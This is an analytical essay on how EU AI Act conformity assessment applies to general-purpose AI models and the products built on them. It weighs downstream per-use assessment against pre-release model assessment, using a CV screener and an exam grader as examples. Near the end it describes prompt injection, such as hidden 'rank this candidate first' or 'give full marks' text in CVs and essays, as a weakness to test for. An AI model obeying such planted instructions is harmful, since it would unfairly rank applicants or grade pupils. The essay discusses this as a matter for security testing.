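# Conformity assessment of general-purpose AI: assessing each downstream use, or declaring safe and unsafe uses in advance

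## What a conformity assessment is and why it depends on the use

In a conformity assessment, a company shows, before it sells a product, that the product meets the legal requirements for its intended use. European Union law has long relied on this procedure for goods such as medical devices and machinery. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends it to AI systems whose uses could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The procedure suits software that does one job fairly well, but it is harder to apply to software built on a large language model, because the model can do many jobs and its developer may not know which of them customers will choose.

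Suppose three companies build products on the same language model. One sells a CV screener that ranks job applicants for recruiters, another sells an exam grader to schools, and the third sells a tool that drafts marketing copy. Under the AI Act, the screener and the grader need a conformity assessment, the marketing tool does not, and the model itself cannot have one.

### From a stated purpose to a risk class

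The procedure begins with the provider, the company that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must state the system's intended purpose. Article 3 of AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archived copy of the law as adopted in 2024, defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Because sales material counts, a company that promises recruiters a ranked shortlist in its brochure has stated a recruitment purpose, even if it mentions only "document analysis" in its manual.

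The purpose then determines whether the system is high-risk, the class that carries the Act's strict requirements. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. Otherwise, the class depends on a list of sensitive uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment and the scoring of exams as examples of high-risk uses, because they affect access to work and education. Drafting marketing copy is not on the Annex III list. The classification does not depend on how well the software works.

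The exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk also depends on purpose. It covers systems that the provider intends for a narrow procedural task, for improving work a human has already finished, for detecting patterns in past human decisions, or for preparing an assessment that someone else will make. A tool that only copied employment dates from CVs into a form could plausibly qualify, but one that ranks the applicants almost certainly could not, since the ranking influences who gets an interview. Ranking people on their personal data also looks very much like profiling, and an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must still write down its reasoning and register the system.

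Nobody has to assess the marketing tool's conformity before it goes on sale, but other parts of the Act still apply. The prohibitions in Article 5 cover it as they do any AI system, and Article 50 contains duties to mark AI-generated content.

### The requirements

A provider of a high-risk system must meet the following requirements, which the Act sets out in Articles 8 to 15:

- **Risk management.** The provider identifies the foreseeable risks of the intended use, evaluates them together with those of foreseeable misuse, reduces them to an acceptable level, and tests the system against metrics and thresholds that it fixed in advance.
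- **Data.** The data for training, validation and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and the setting in which the system will work.
- **Documentation.** The provider prepares a technical file for the authorities and instructions for deployers, the organisations that use the system in their own work.
- **Logging.** The system automatically records events over its lifetime, so that people can trace what it did.
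- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- **Accuracy and robustness.** The system must perform consistently, withstand errors and resist attack, and the provider must declare its accuracy in the instructions.

Article 8 ties all these requirements to the system's intended purpose. For the CV screener, representative data means CVs from the kinds of applicant the recruiters will see, and a sensible test might compare how the tool ranks equally qualified men and women. For the exam grader, the data are pupils' answers, and the test might measure agreement with experienced examiners. The grader's provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, which is hardly a concern for a tool that screens senior accountants. Oversight differs too, because a recruiter needs a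 way to retrieve a rejected applicant, while a teacher needs a way to re-mark an exam script. Showing that the screener meets these requirements therefore does not show that the grader meets any of them, even though both use the same model.

AGORA's copy of the Act defines "performance" as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", so even this term has no meaning in the Act apart from a purpose.

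Providers cannot reduce the scope of the assessment just by describing the purpose narrowly, because they must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. An obvious example would be recruiters who stop opening the CVs and reject the bottom half of the ranking. But the provider still has to settle the purpose before it can identify misuses, because misuse is a departure from that purpose.

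### Who does the checking

Article 43 sets out two routes for the assessment. In the first, called internal control, the provider carries out the assessment itself. In the second, the provider pays a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has authorised to do this work, to examine its quality management system and technical documentation.

Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as remote identification or emotion recognition, may need an outside check by a notified body. Providers of systems for the other uses follow internal control, including the makers of the CV screener and the exam grader. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to these other uses, but it must consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

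Providers of biometric systems can choose their assessment route only if they have applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards with a special legal status, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If those do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, the provider must use a notified body.

The conformity assessment for AI in a product such as a medical device follows the procedure in that product's safety law, with the AI Act's requirements added. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarifies that manufacturers do not have to use an outside assessor just because their product contains high-risk AI. If the product's safety law lets them rely on harmonised standards instead, they can still do so, provided the standards they apply also cover the AI requirements.

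Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements. The provider takes legal responsibility for that statement and must keep the document available to the authorities for ten years. This document is unrelated to a declaration of uses, in which a provider sets out at release which uses of its product it foresees as safe or unsafe. The provider then adds the CE marking, the European conformity mark, in digital form if the product is digital. For most Annex III uses, it also registers itself and the system in an EU database. The provider must complete these steps before the system goes on sale.

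A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years before it needs renewal. On either route, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. If the exam grader's provider began selling it to predict which pupils will drop out, its intended purpose would change and the old assessment would no longer cover it.

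A harder case is when the developer of the underlying model replaces it with a new version. If the grader's provider planned for such an update in its assessment, the change is not a substantial modification. If the provider did not plan for it, and the new version makes the grader mark some groups of pupils more harshly, the change probably is a substantial modification, even though another company made it.

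### Models and systems

The Act distinguishes a model from the products that contain it. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be integrated into many different systems. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product, such as a chat assistant, that is based on such a model and serves many purposes. The CV screener, the exam grader and the marketing tool are also systems, but each serves only one purpose. The companies that sell them are downstream providers, meaning they build a model into their own system.

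Conformity assessment applies only to AI systems, not to models. The Act defines it as a demonstration about "a high-risk AI system", and defines the CE marking as a provider's indication that an AI system conforms. A model on its own therefore has no risk class under Article 6, goes through no conformity assessment and carries no CE marking. A developer's claim that its model is "CE-marked under the AI Act" would make no legal sense.

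The Act sets duties for model developers in a separate chapter. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and models according to their capabilities. Broadly, developers of general-purpose models must document the model and give information to the companies that build on it. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that can spread through the many products built on one model. The Commission alone supervises these duties. Developers can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply, but according to the 2026 regulation, such codes give no presumption of conformity. A developer that fulfils all these duties has still not shown that its model is fit to rank job applicants.

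This arrangement arose partly because the Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by levels of risk and had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on these models during the negotiations. It applies alongside the older product-safety procedure and does not change how that procedure works.

The 2026 amendments kept to the same pattern. They introduced a list of codes that specify which kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models, but it is a technology code, for use alongside another code that identifies the relevant product law or biometric use. A body could therefore be competent to assess a medical device that contains a language model, but there is no code for assessing the language model alone.

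### A procedure that needs a purpose

To assess a general-purpose model without a specific use, the developer would have to state an intended purpose. An honest statement would be something like "language tasks", which doesn't show whether the use is high-risk. The data would have to represent the people on whom the system will be used, but these might be job applicants in Portugal or pupils in Finland, or the system might not be used on people at all. The developer would also have to declare a level of accuracy without knowing the task. It could instead assess the model for every high-risk use it can think of, but that might mean hundreds of assessments, many of them for products that no one will ever build, and it would still miss the uses nobody had thought of.

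General-purpose systems pose a different problem. A chat assistant is a system, so the procedure could in principle apply to it, but its provider may describe it as a general assistant and a recruiter can still paste fifty CVs into it. Article 25 partly addresses this by making a company that gives such a system a high-risk purpose the provider of that high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The original provider can also state that its product must not be used for high-risk purposes. The effect of such a statement is disputed, and the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines address it.

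There are broadly four ways to respond to the mismatch. Each downstream company can assess its own use, as the Act now requires for high-risk systems. A regulator or an outside body could assess the model once, before release. The developer could declare in advance which uses are safe and which are not, and recommend mitigations for the doubtful ones. Or downstream companies could keep assessing their own uses but draw on shared evidence about the model. These approaches can be combined, and the disagreement is largely about which to rely on most.

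### When the duties begin

None of this binds anyone yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, with a further year for AI in regulated products. The European Union's amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, and moved the dates:

| High-risk because of | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| A use in Annex III | CV screener, exam grader | 2 December 2027 |
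| A product law in Annex I | AI safety component of a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation attributes the delay mainly to late standards and guidance, and to member states being late in setting up the required national authorities. The new dates postpone the requirements themselves and the provider's duty to go through the assessment, but not Article 43, which describes the procedure. As of December 2026 the Act has therefore not obliged any provider to complete a conformity assessment, so there is no track record of compulsory assessments.

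The new duties also don't apply to a high-risk system lawfully placed on the market before the relevant date until the provider significantly changes its design. A CV screener that goes on sale in November 2027 and then stays the same would need no assessment. This exemption may be of little use for products built on frequently updated language models, since a new model could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include a grader for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

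### The state of the standards

The Act's requirements are general, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into something an engineer can check. European standards organisations write these standards at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard against the Act and a reference to it has appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

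One AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has got that far. In July, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC, the two organisations responsible for the work, announced its publication. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after a Commission decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules.

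EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires a provider to have written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its systems. These apply more to the company than to any one product, so one set could presumably cover both a CV screener and an exam grader. The first standard to arrive is therefore also one of the least dependent on any particular use. It does not specify how accurate a grader must be or which applicants a screener's test data must represent.

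Standards closer to those questions are still in draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, entered enquiry in May 2026, the stage at which national members and other interested parties comment. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* shows the cybersecurity draft at the same stage and lists its publication date as 12 January 2027. That date is only planned, and the Commission would still have to review the standard after publication.

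To speed up their work, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a standard which passes its enquiry can skip the usual formal vote, with the comments held over for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. It means that a sound objection may not change the text until after companies have begun to rely on it. The process has also been criticised for a lack of transparency. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's maladministration watchdog, called on the Commission to make the drafting more transparent.

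If the standards are still delayed, the Commission can in some circumstances write its own common specifications, which have the same legal effect. Without standards or common specifications, the makers of the CV screener and the exam grader would still use internal control, but they would have to argue from the wording of the Act that their data are representative enough and their accuracy appropriate. Providers of biometric systems would have no choice but to go to a notified body.

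## The case for assessing each use downstream

Assessing each use downstream is the option closest to current law. A company that sells a product for hiring, or decides to use a general-purpose product for hiring, assesses that use. The developer of the underlying model or assistant supplies information but has no other part in the assessment. Software trade associations have argued for this division since before the Act was final. It would spare many of their members much work, but the argument for it is serious.

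### Why start from the use

The main argument is that the danger comes from what people do with the software. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool that compares a CV with a job advertisement is not high-risk if a candidate uses it to get suggested improvements, but is high-risk if it ranks candidates for a recruiter. The same language model could do both jobs from almost the same input, but in the second case an employer acts on the output, and someone may lose an interview because of it. A test of the model alone could not detect that difference.

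The company that chooses the use also knows more about it. The maker of a CV screener can find out which jobs its customers fill, what the applications look like and whether anyone reads the rejected ones. A model developer can check whether its model scores identical CVs differently under different names, but it cannot check what happens when a recruiter with 300 applications reads only the first 20. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, told the Commission in July, in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), that providers of general-purpose systems may be unable to effectively control specific downstream uses, or even to see them.

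Another argument for downstream assessment is accountability. BSA argues in *Draft Guidelines … Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (September 2026) that a single, identifiable provider serves regulators and users better than several companies that share responsibility. If a rejected applicant complains about the CV screener, the authority can go to the company that signed the declaration of conformity. If the screener's maker, the assistant's maker and the model developer shared responsibility, each could blame another company's part.

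The argument from knowledge also counts against downstream assessment. The screener's maker knows the applicants, but not what data the model learned from or why this month's version ranks people with career breaks lower than last month's did. Downstream assessment therefore needs information from upstream, and its supporters accept this. About fifteen associations, including BSA and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, wrote to the Council and the Parliament in September 2023, while the two were negotiating the Act. According to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023), the associations asked the negotiators to concentrate on high-risk uses and not to put strict requirements on building blocks or general-purpose systems. They also wanted companies to share relevant information along the supply chain, and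 developers to be free to prohibit high-risk uses or limit their liability for what third parties do.

The associations got part of what they asked for. The high-risk duties still depended on the use, but the negotiators added duties for model developers. The requests for shared information and for freedom to prohibit uses also turned out to conflict, because of how the Act transfers responsibility from one company to another.

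### How Article 25 moves the duties

A company that builds a CV screener on a language model and sells it under its own name is the provider from the start. Article 25(1) sets out three circumstances in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a system already on the market.

The first trigger is rebranding. Suppose a recruitment agency buys the screener and offers it to clients under the agency's own name. The agency becomes the provider even if it has not changed the software. The two companies can allocate the obligations differently by contract, so the original maker, which knows the software, might continue to do the assessment. This trigger applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so it does not cover an agency that puts its logo on a tool for drafting marketing copy.

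The second is a substantial modification to a high-risk system that leaves it high-risk. Suppose a supermarket chain retrains the screener on its past hires, and nearly all the warehouse workers among them were men. Unless the maker's assessment already covered such retraining, the chain probably becomes the provider of the modified screener and must assess it again. The law firm Freshfields warns in *EU AI Act unpacked 22* that when employers customise high-risk systems because they are unhappy with the products on sale, whether they become providers will often depend on the individual case.

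The third trigger is a change of purpose that makes a system high-risk. A start-up that writes instructions for a general chat assistant to rank CVs and sells the result as a screener becomes the provider of a high-risk system. So does a company that buys the marketing tool and sets it up to score applicants' cover letters. This trigger matters most for general-purpose AI, since the other two apply only to systems that are already high-risk.

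Under Article 25(2), the original company then stops being the provider of that system, though it remains the provider of the copies it sells to others. It must still give the new provider the necessary information, reasonable technical access and other help with the conformity assessment. But this duty does not apply if the original company has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A developer that prohibits high-risk uses, as the associations wanted, can therefore also withhold information that a downstream assessment needs. A start-up that ignored the prohibition may have little right to complain, but the job applicants would still be screened by a system that its provider could not fully examine.

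### Low-risk parts of a high-risk system

Many products combine several AI systems, and the current dispute over downstream assessment is largely about these products. Suppose the CV screener has two parts from different companies. A parser extracts dates, degrees and job titles from each CV and puts them in a table, and a ranking engine then scores the applicants. The parser would probably be exempt on its own, since the European Commission gives a tool that organises CV information in a searchable database as an example of an exempt system. It is less clear whether the parser stays exempt as part of the screener.

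In paragraph 75 of the draft, the Commission treats several AI systems as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. If the combination is meant for a high-risk use, it is high-risk and the exemptions for individual modules no longer apply. The same goes for AI agents that act together towards a high-risk purpose. Under paragraph 90, a system that performs only a narrow procedural task is not exempt when it is part of such a combination.

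Paragraph 76 allows an exception for functions that are separable and do not feed or structure outputs that materially influence an individual case. A tool that schedules interviews should qualify, but the parser probably would not, because the ranking engine works directly from the parser's table.

The Commission's stated reason is to prevent circumvention. A vendor could otherwise split its screener into a parser, a "similarity calculator" and a "sorting utility", claim an exemption for each, and sell a ranking tool that nobody had assessed. There is also a good technical reason. If the parser drops foreign degrees, applicants who hold them will rank lower even when the ranking engine works perfectly, so checking the engine alone would miss the problem. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) advises companies that they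 cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting functions.

BSA objects that under these paragraphs, a company that develops a low-risk component becomes the developer of a high-risk system because of another company's decision, which it does not control. BSA argues that Article 25 already places responsibility on whoever puts the low-risk system to a high-risk use. BSA also calls the tests in paragraph 76 unworkable and fears that "material influence" could extend to an entire business process.

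BSA is right that this outcome would make no sense, but paragraph 75 does not clearly lead to it. That paragraph determines the combined system's class but not who its provider is. Under the Act's ordinary definition, the provider would be the company that puts the combined system on the market. The Commission also states in paragraph 78 that a provider assesses the intended use before its own system goes on sale. At that point, the maker of a general CV parser may not know which products will contain it.

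Paragraph 90 is more troubling because the Commission describes the component itself as high-risk, regardless of who combined it with the rest. Read literally, this could require the parser's maker to assess a screener it has never seen. The Commission could remove most of the difficulty by adding a sentence saying that the company that assembles the system is the provider of the whole. The rule would still cover a vendor that splits up its own product. The assembler would also have a legal means of getting the facts it needs about the parser, because Article 25(4) requires component suppliers to agree in writing to give the high-risk system's provider the necessary information and technical access.

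BSA's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. BSA wants a threshold that excludes ordinary summarising tools, but a tool might reduce each CV to three sentences for the recruiter. Under the Commission's draft, output can count as preparatory if it is only general, supplementary information, and a summary of one person's CV does not fit that description easily. If the summary omits a qualification, the applicant may lose the interview, as they might with a low score.

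### An employer with a chat assistant

A harder case for the downstream view arises when no company has built a hiring product. A firm with 30 employees advertises for a bookkeeper and receives 200 applications. The office manager pastes the CVs into an ordinary chat assistant and asks for the ten best.

Ranking applicants is a high-risk use. It makes no difference that the manager will read the ten CVs before inviting anyone, because the Commission states that human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the high-risk list. Who must assess the ranking depends on how the assistant's maker has described its product, and on a disputed reading of Article 25:

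| Situation | Who is the provider? | Who must assess the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own materials leave hiring within the assistant's purpose | The maker | The maker; the firm has a deployer's duties |
| The maker excludes hiring, and the firm's use counts as a change of purpose | The firm | The firm |
| The maker excludes hiring, and the firm's use counts only as misuse | Nobody, for this use | Nobody |

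The first situation could be common if the Commission keeps paragraph 12 of its draft, under which a broadly marketed assistant may count as high-risk unless its maker consistently excludes high-risk uses. BSA rejects that approach and defends the second reading, in which any downstream high-risk use of a general-purpose system changes its intended purpose, so the company that chose the use is responsible for it. DLA Piper takes a similar view, arguing that the user decides what a multi-purpose assistant is for.

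The Act's wording gives some support to the third reading. The office manager has not rewritten any manual or brochure, only used the product outside its stated purpose, which looks like misuse. But Article 25(1) names deployers among those who can become providers, and its third trigger expressly mentions general-purpose systems. The second reading is therefore probably better if the firm deliberately adopts the assistant for hiring, and stronger still if the firm gives the assistant standing instructions and a name of its own. Freshfields concludes that an employer that does this with ChatGPT or Gemini to answer staff questions could be a provider. It is much less clear that one employee who breaks company rules can change the purpose on the firm's behalf.

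If the firm is the provider, it has the same duties as a commercial maker of CV screeners. It could meet some of them by writing down the purpose, keeping the prompts and answers, and having someone read the rejected CVs. It can also submit the same CVs under men's and women's names, or in a different order, and see whether the ranking changes.

Measuring how the assistant treats real applicants is harder. Suppose it shortlists 50% of men but only 40% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need nearly 400 applicants of each sex, but it has 200 in total. The assistant's maker might also replace the model halfway through the test. The firm would still have to prepare a technical file and set up a quality management system. Small companies may use a simplified system, but the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation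 of the AI Act with clear guidelines* still lists the guidelines explaining it as forthcoming.

A firm seems very unlikely to do all this to fill one vacancy. Advocates of assessing the model before release emphasize this burden on small companies.

Defenders of the downstream view have a good reply. The hiring firm can avoid these duties by buying a screener that a specialist company has already assessed, which makes the firm only a deployer. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists a deployer's duties: following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it, keeping its logs and, where required, informing workers' representatives. Alternatively, the hiring firm can keep the chat assistant for tasks that are likely to be exempt, such as putting CVs into a common format or arranging interviews. On this view, the heavy duties are useful because they steer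 employers towards products that someone has tested for hiring.

BSA also wants to widen the exemption to cover tools that sort applicants by whether they have the required experience, as long as a recruiter sets the criteria beforehand and reviews the result. That would cover much of what small employers probably want from an assistant. However, an assistant that fails to recognise a foreign job title as bookkeeping experience could exclude a good candidate, just as a ranking could. The recruiter's review would help only if it included the people the assistant had screened out.

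The replies work less well when the employer does not know what its staff are doing. *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an article by the journalist Luca Bertuzzi in CEE Legal Matters, describes a company whose employee screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot although Microsoft's terms forbid it. Management might first hear of this when a rejected applicant uses data protection law to ask how the company reached its decision. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Bertuzzi that the provisions could be a "massive time bomb", since companies may become providers without realising it. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €3 million would risk a fine of up to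 €90,000.

Victoria Hordern of the law firm Taylor Wessing said in the same article that companies try to anticipate such use through policies and training. This is harder for companies without a legal department. Article 25 may well identify someone to hold responsible once the misuse comes to light. But a conformity assessment is supposed to happen before a system affects anyone, and here the applicants would already have been ranked without one.

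The European Commission promised to address these questions in guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, due during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In its May draft on classification, the Commission added that these separate guidelines would explain in more detail when each of the three triggers in Article 25(1) applies. No draft of them appears to have been public by early December 2026, so the firm looking for a bookkeeper still has no official answer to whether it would be a provider when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

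## The case for assessing the model once, before release

The firm that ranks bookkeepers with a chat assistant, like other small companies that build on the same model, can find out very little about that model. These companies would be better off if the developer had to show once, before release, that the model was sound, and an independent body checked the evidence.

EU lawmakers considered versions of this idea in 2022 and 2023, before agreeing on the present Act. The 2022 drafts did not yet distinguish models from systems, so their term "general purpose AI system" covers both a language model on its own and a chat assistant built on it.

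### The Future of Life Institute's proposal

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, made this case most directly in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*. The paper, published in May 2022 while the Council was still drafting its position, proposed three new articles for the Act.

Under Article 4a, the developer would have to meet Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, in full, but the other high-risk requirements, such as those on risk management, data, logging and human oversight, only "to the fullest extent possible". It would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, give safety information to companies along the supply chain, register the system in the EU database, and regularly check for new risks, including any found in novel uses.

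Article 4b required a conformity assessment before release. A notified body would examine the developer's quality management system and technical documentation, and the developer would then sign an EU declaration of conformity and add the CE marking. The Act now allows internal control for a CV screener, but under Article 4b the developer of the language model inside it would have needed an outside assessor.

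Article 4c would have made a company that rebranded the system, substantially modified it or changed its purpose "one of the providers", alongside the developer. Under the present Act, such a company replaces the original provider. The institute's wording was a little careless, since it also made the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply", and those conditions are the cases in which a second company becomes a provider. But its explanation makes clear that it wanted both companies to be responsible.

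Articles 4a and 4b were also hard to reconcile. The notified body was supposed to confirm compliance with all the high-risk requirements, but the developer had to meet most of them only as far as possible. A company buying access to a language model could not have told whether its CE marking meant that the training data met the legal requirement or only that the developer had tried to meet it.

### Reasons for checking the model

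The institute's main reason was that one flaw can spread to many products. It estimated that a single language system could support several hundred applications, and cited research that found anti-Muslim bias in one such system. A bias like that could affect news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and small companies might discover it only while experimenting.

Muller (2023), in *General Purpose AI*, a policy brief for the Dutch organisation ALLAI, adds that biases can become entrenched as fewer models inform more decisions. If twenty employers use screening tools built on the same model, and that model undervalues foreign degrees, an applicant with a foreign degree may be rejected by all twenty employers instead of just one.

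Another reason is that the developer has access to things that downstream companies lack. ALLAI made this argument before the institute repeated it in its paper. Muller argued that if the law requires less of developers, downstream companies must meet the high-risk requirements themselves, which might be too much for small firms or "perhaps even technically impossible". Voluntary help from the developer would not solve this, because it would leave those firms completely dependent on the developer.

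Muller supports the claim by going through Articles 9 to 15 one at a time, and finds only a few elements that are hard for a developer to meet without knowing the use. These include oversight measures that the deployer has to carry out and a rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. Muller argues that other elements are possible only if the developer builds them in. The main examples are logging and the technical means of human oversight.

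"Technically impossible" is a fair description of the data requirement for a company that only rents access to a model, but it is an exaggeration for logging. The maker of a CV screener cannot examine the training data or find out whether the developer knew of a bias and left it in. It can, however, record every CV it sends to the model and every score it gets back, and give recruiters a button to overrule the score. Muller also did not consider whether anyone could meet the requirements in full. If nobody can, moving them to the developer would not help.

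The institute also argued that assessing the model once would reduce the burden on hundreds of downstream companies, but this does not follow from its own articles. Under Article 4c, a company that turned the model into a CV screener would still be a provider, with a provider's duties. The company would save work only if it could rely on the notified body's findings instead of repeating the tests, and the proposal has no rule allowing this.

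### The Council's version

The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) also numbers its new articles 4a to 4c, but they are not the institute's articles. "Article 4b" in a document from this period could therefore mean either an outside assessment or a self-assessment, depending on which draft the writer meant. None of the six articles became law.

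| Article | Future of Life Institute, May 2022 | Council, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 4a | Lists the developer's duties | Limits the developer's duties mainly to those in Article 4b |
| 4b | Requires assessment by a notified body | Applies the high-risk requirements, with assessment by internal control |
| 4c | Makes downstream companies providers alongside the developer | Exempts developers that exclude all high-risk uses |

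The Council's Article 4b covered any general purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. A capable language model can rank CVs and grade exams, so the article would have covered nearly every such model unless its developer used the exemption. The developer would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, carry out the assessment itself, and give the necessary information to companies that built high-risk products on its system.

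This left the Council with requirements that depend on a system's intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, point out that systems without one already existed when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. GPT-3 had come out the year before. They compare the later additions on general-purpose AI to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The Council responded by reading every reference to the intended purpose as a reference to "possible use" in a high-risk setting. Taken literally, this would require a developer to have data representative of job applicants, school pupils, borrowers and everyone else on whom a high-risk product might be used.

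The Council did not intend the requirements to apply quite so literally. The Commission was to adapt them in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, taking account of technical feasibility and how companies along the supply chain divide the work. Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) noted that this postponed the hardest question.

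The German digital industry association Bitkom opposed covering general-purpose AI in the Act at all, arguing that this undermined the Act's risk-based approach. But Bitkom's *Comment on the Council’s General Approach* (2022) also proposed an amendment that would assign each requirement to the company best able to control the relevant risk. This seems a better starting point than assigning every requirement to one company. For instance, the developer would be responsible for the training data, and the screener's maker for how recruiters see the ranking.

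Under ALLAI's approach, a general-purpose system would be high-risk whenever someone could reasonably foresee a high-risk use. Such systems might therefore always have to comply with the high-risk requirements, even when a customer only wanted marketing copy. Bitkom objected to this consequence, but Muller accepted it and thought it would improve the quality of general-purpose systems overall.

### The objection from the number of uses

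The best-known objection, made in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023), concerns risk management under Article 9. Risk management for a CV screener covers the risks of ranking applicants, but for a general-purpose model under the Council's text it would have to cover every possible high-risk use, each with its own affected people, likely errors and safeguards.

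Hacker and colleagues argue that requiring developers to manage the risks of every conceivable high-risk use may be "overly burdensome and unnecessary". They reason that the developers of ChatGPT cannot realistically anticipate and mitigate every risk to health, safety and fundamental rights across all those uses, and that whoever uses the model for a particular high-risk purpose, such as scoring résumés, can manage the risks of that purpose. In *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, written for a committee of the German parliament, Hacker (2023) adds that developers would have to assess and mitigate hypothetical risks that may never materialise.

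Another concern in the testimony is that the rules will entrench the largest developers if only they can afford to comply. ALLAI also worried about concentration, but because heavy downstream duties would give developers an advantage over their customers. Both effects are plausible. The Council's approach hurts small companies that train their own models and helps those that build on someone else's. The second group is probably much larger, since far more companies use large models than train them, but that does not make the Council's duties easier to carry out.

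The objection is strong against the Council's draft but weaker against the institute's, whose duty to manage risks "to the fullest extent possible" would not require a developer to deal with every conceivable use. That flexibility also means that nobody could know in advance how much risk management was enough.

Hacker and colleagues would still regulate models, applying a version of the data requirement to developers because the best place to deal with bias is where a developer collects and selects its training data. The testimony proposes three layers: minimum standards for all models, high-risk duties for specific uses, and rights for companies to get information from one another. It opposes only model-level risk assessment and risk management. Hacker therefore criticised the European Parliament's May 2023 draft, which required every developer of a "foundation model" (a broadly trained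 model adaptable to many tasks) to manage foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts. In Hacker's view, this amounted to classifying all such models as high-risk.

### Testing a model without a named use

Supporters of assessing the model once can reply that some properties matter in almost any use. Muller proposed applying Article 15, particularly its cybersecurity requirement, to all AI systems, whatever their risk level. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes the duties then planned for the most powerful models as general and independent of the final application.

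The case for assessing the model once is clearest for security. A tester can check whether a model reveals personal data from its training set or obeys instructions hidden in a document. An applicant who hides "rank this candidate first" in a CV exploits the same weakness as a pupil who hides "give full marks" in an essay. It would make sense to test the model for this weakness once and share the result with everyone who builds on it. A tester can also check whether a model's answers change when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning.

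The reply is less convincing for the rest of Article 15. The institute wanted developers to meet the whole article and promised that an outside assessment would "guarantee" to users that general-purpose systems were accurate. But a model that summarises letters accurately may be poor at marking chemistry exams, so no notified body could certify its accuracy without choosing a task. Muller recognised this and thought developers could meet the accuracy and robustness requirements only if the law limited those requirements to reasonably foreseeable uses, which brings back the list of uses that Hacker and colleagues wanted to avoid.

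Even when a test can be run without knowing how a model will be used, the pass mark often depends on the use. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, suggest that regulators might investigate a job-evaluation system if its scores consistently differed by 20% between protected groups, but might set a much lower threshold for a system that controls access to medical care. A 10% difference could then be tolerable in the job-evaluation system and unacceptable in the medical one. An assessor who examined only the model could report the difference, but could not say whether the model had passed.

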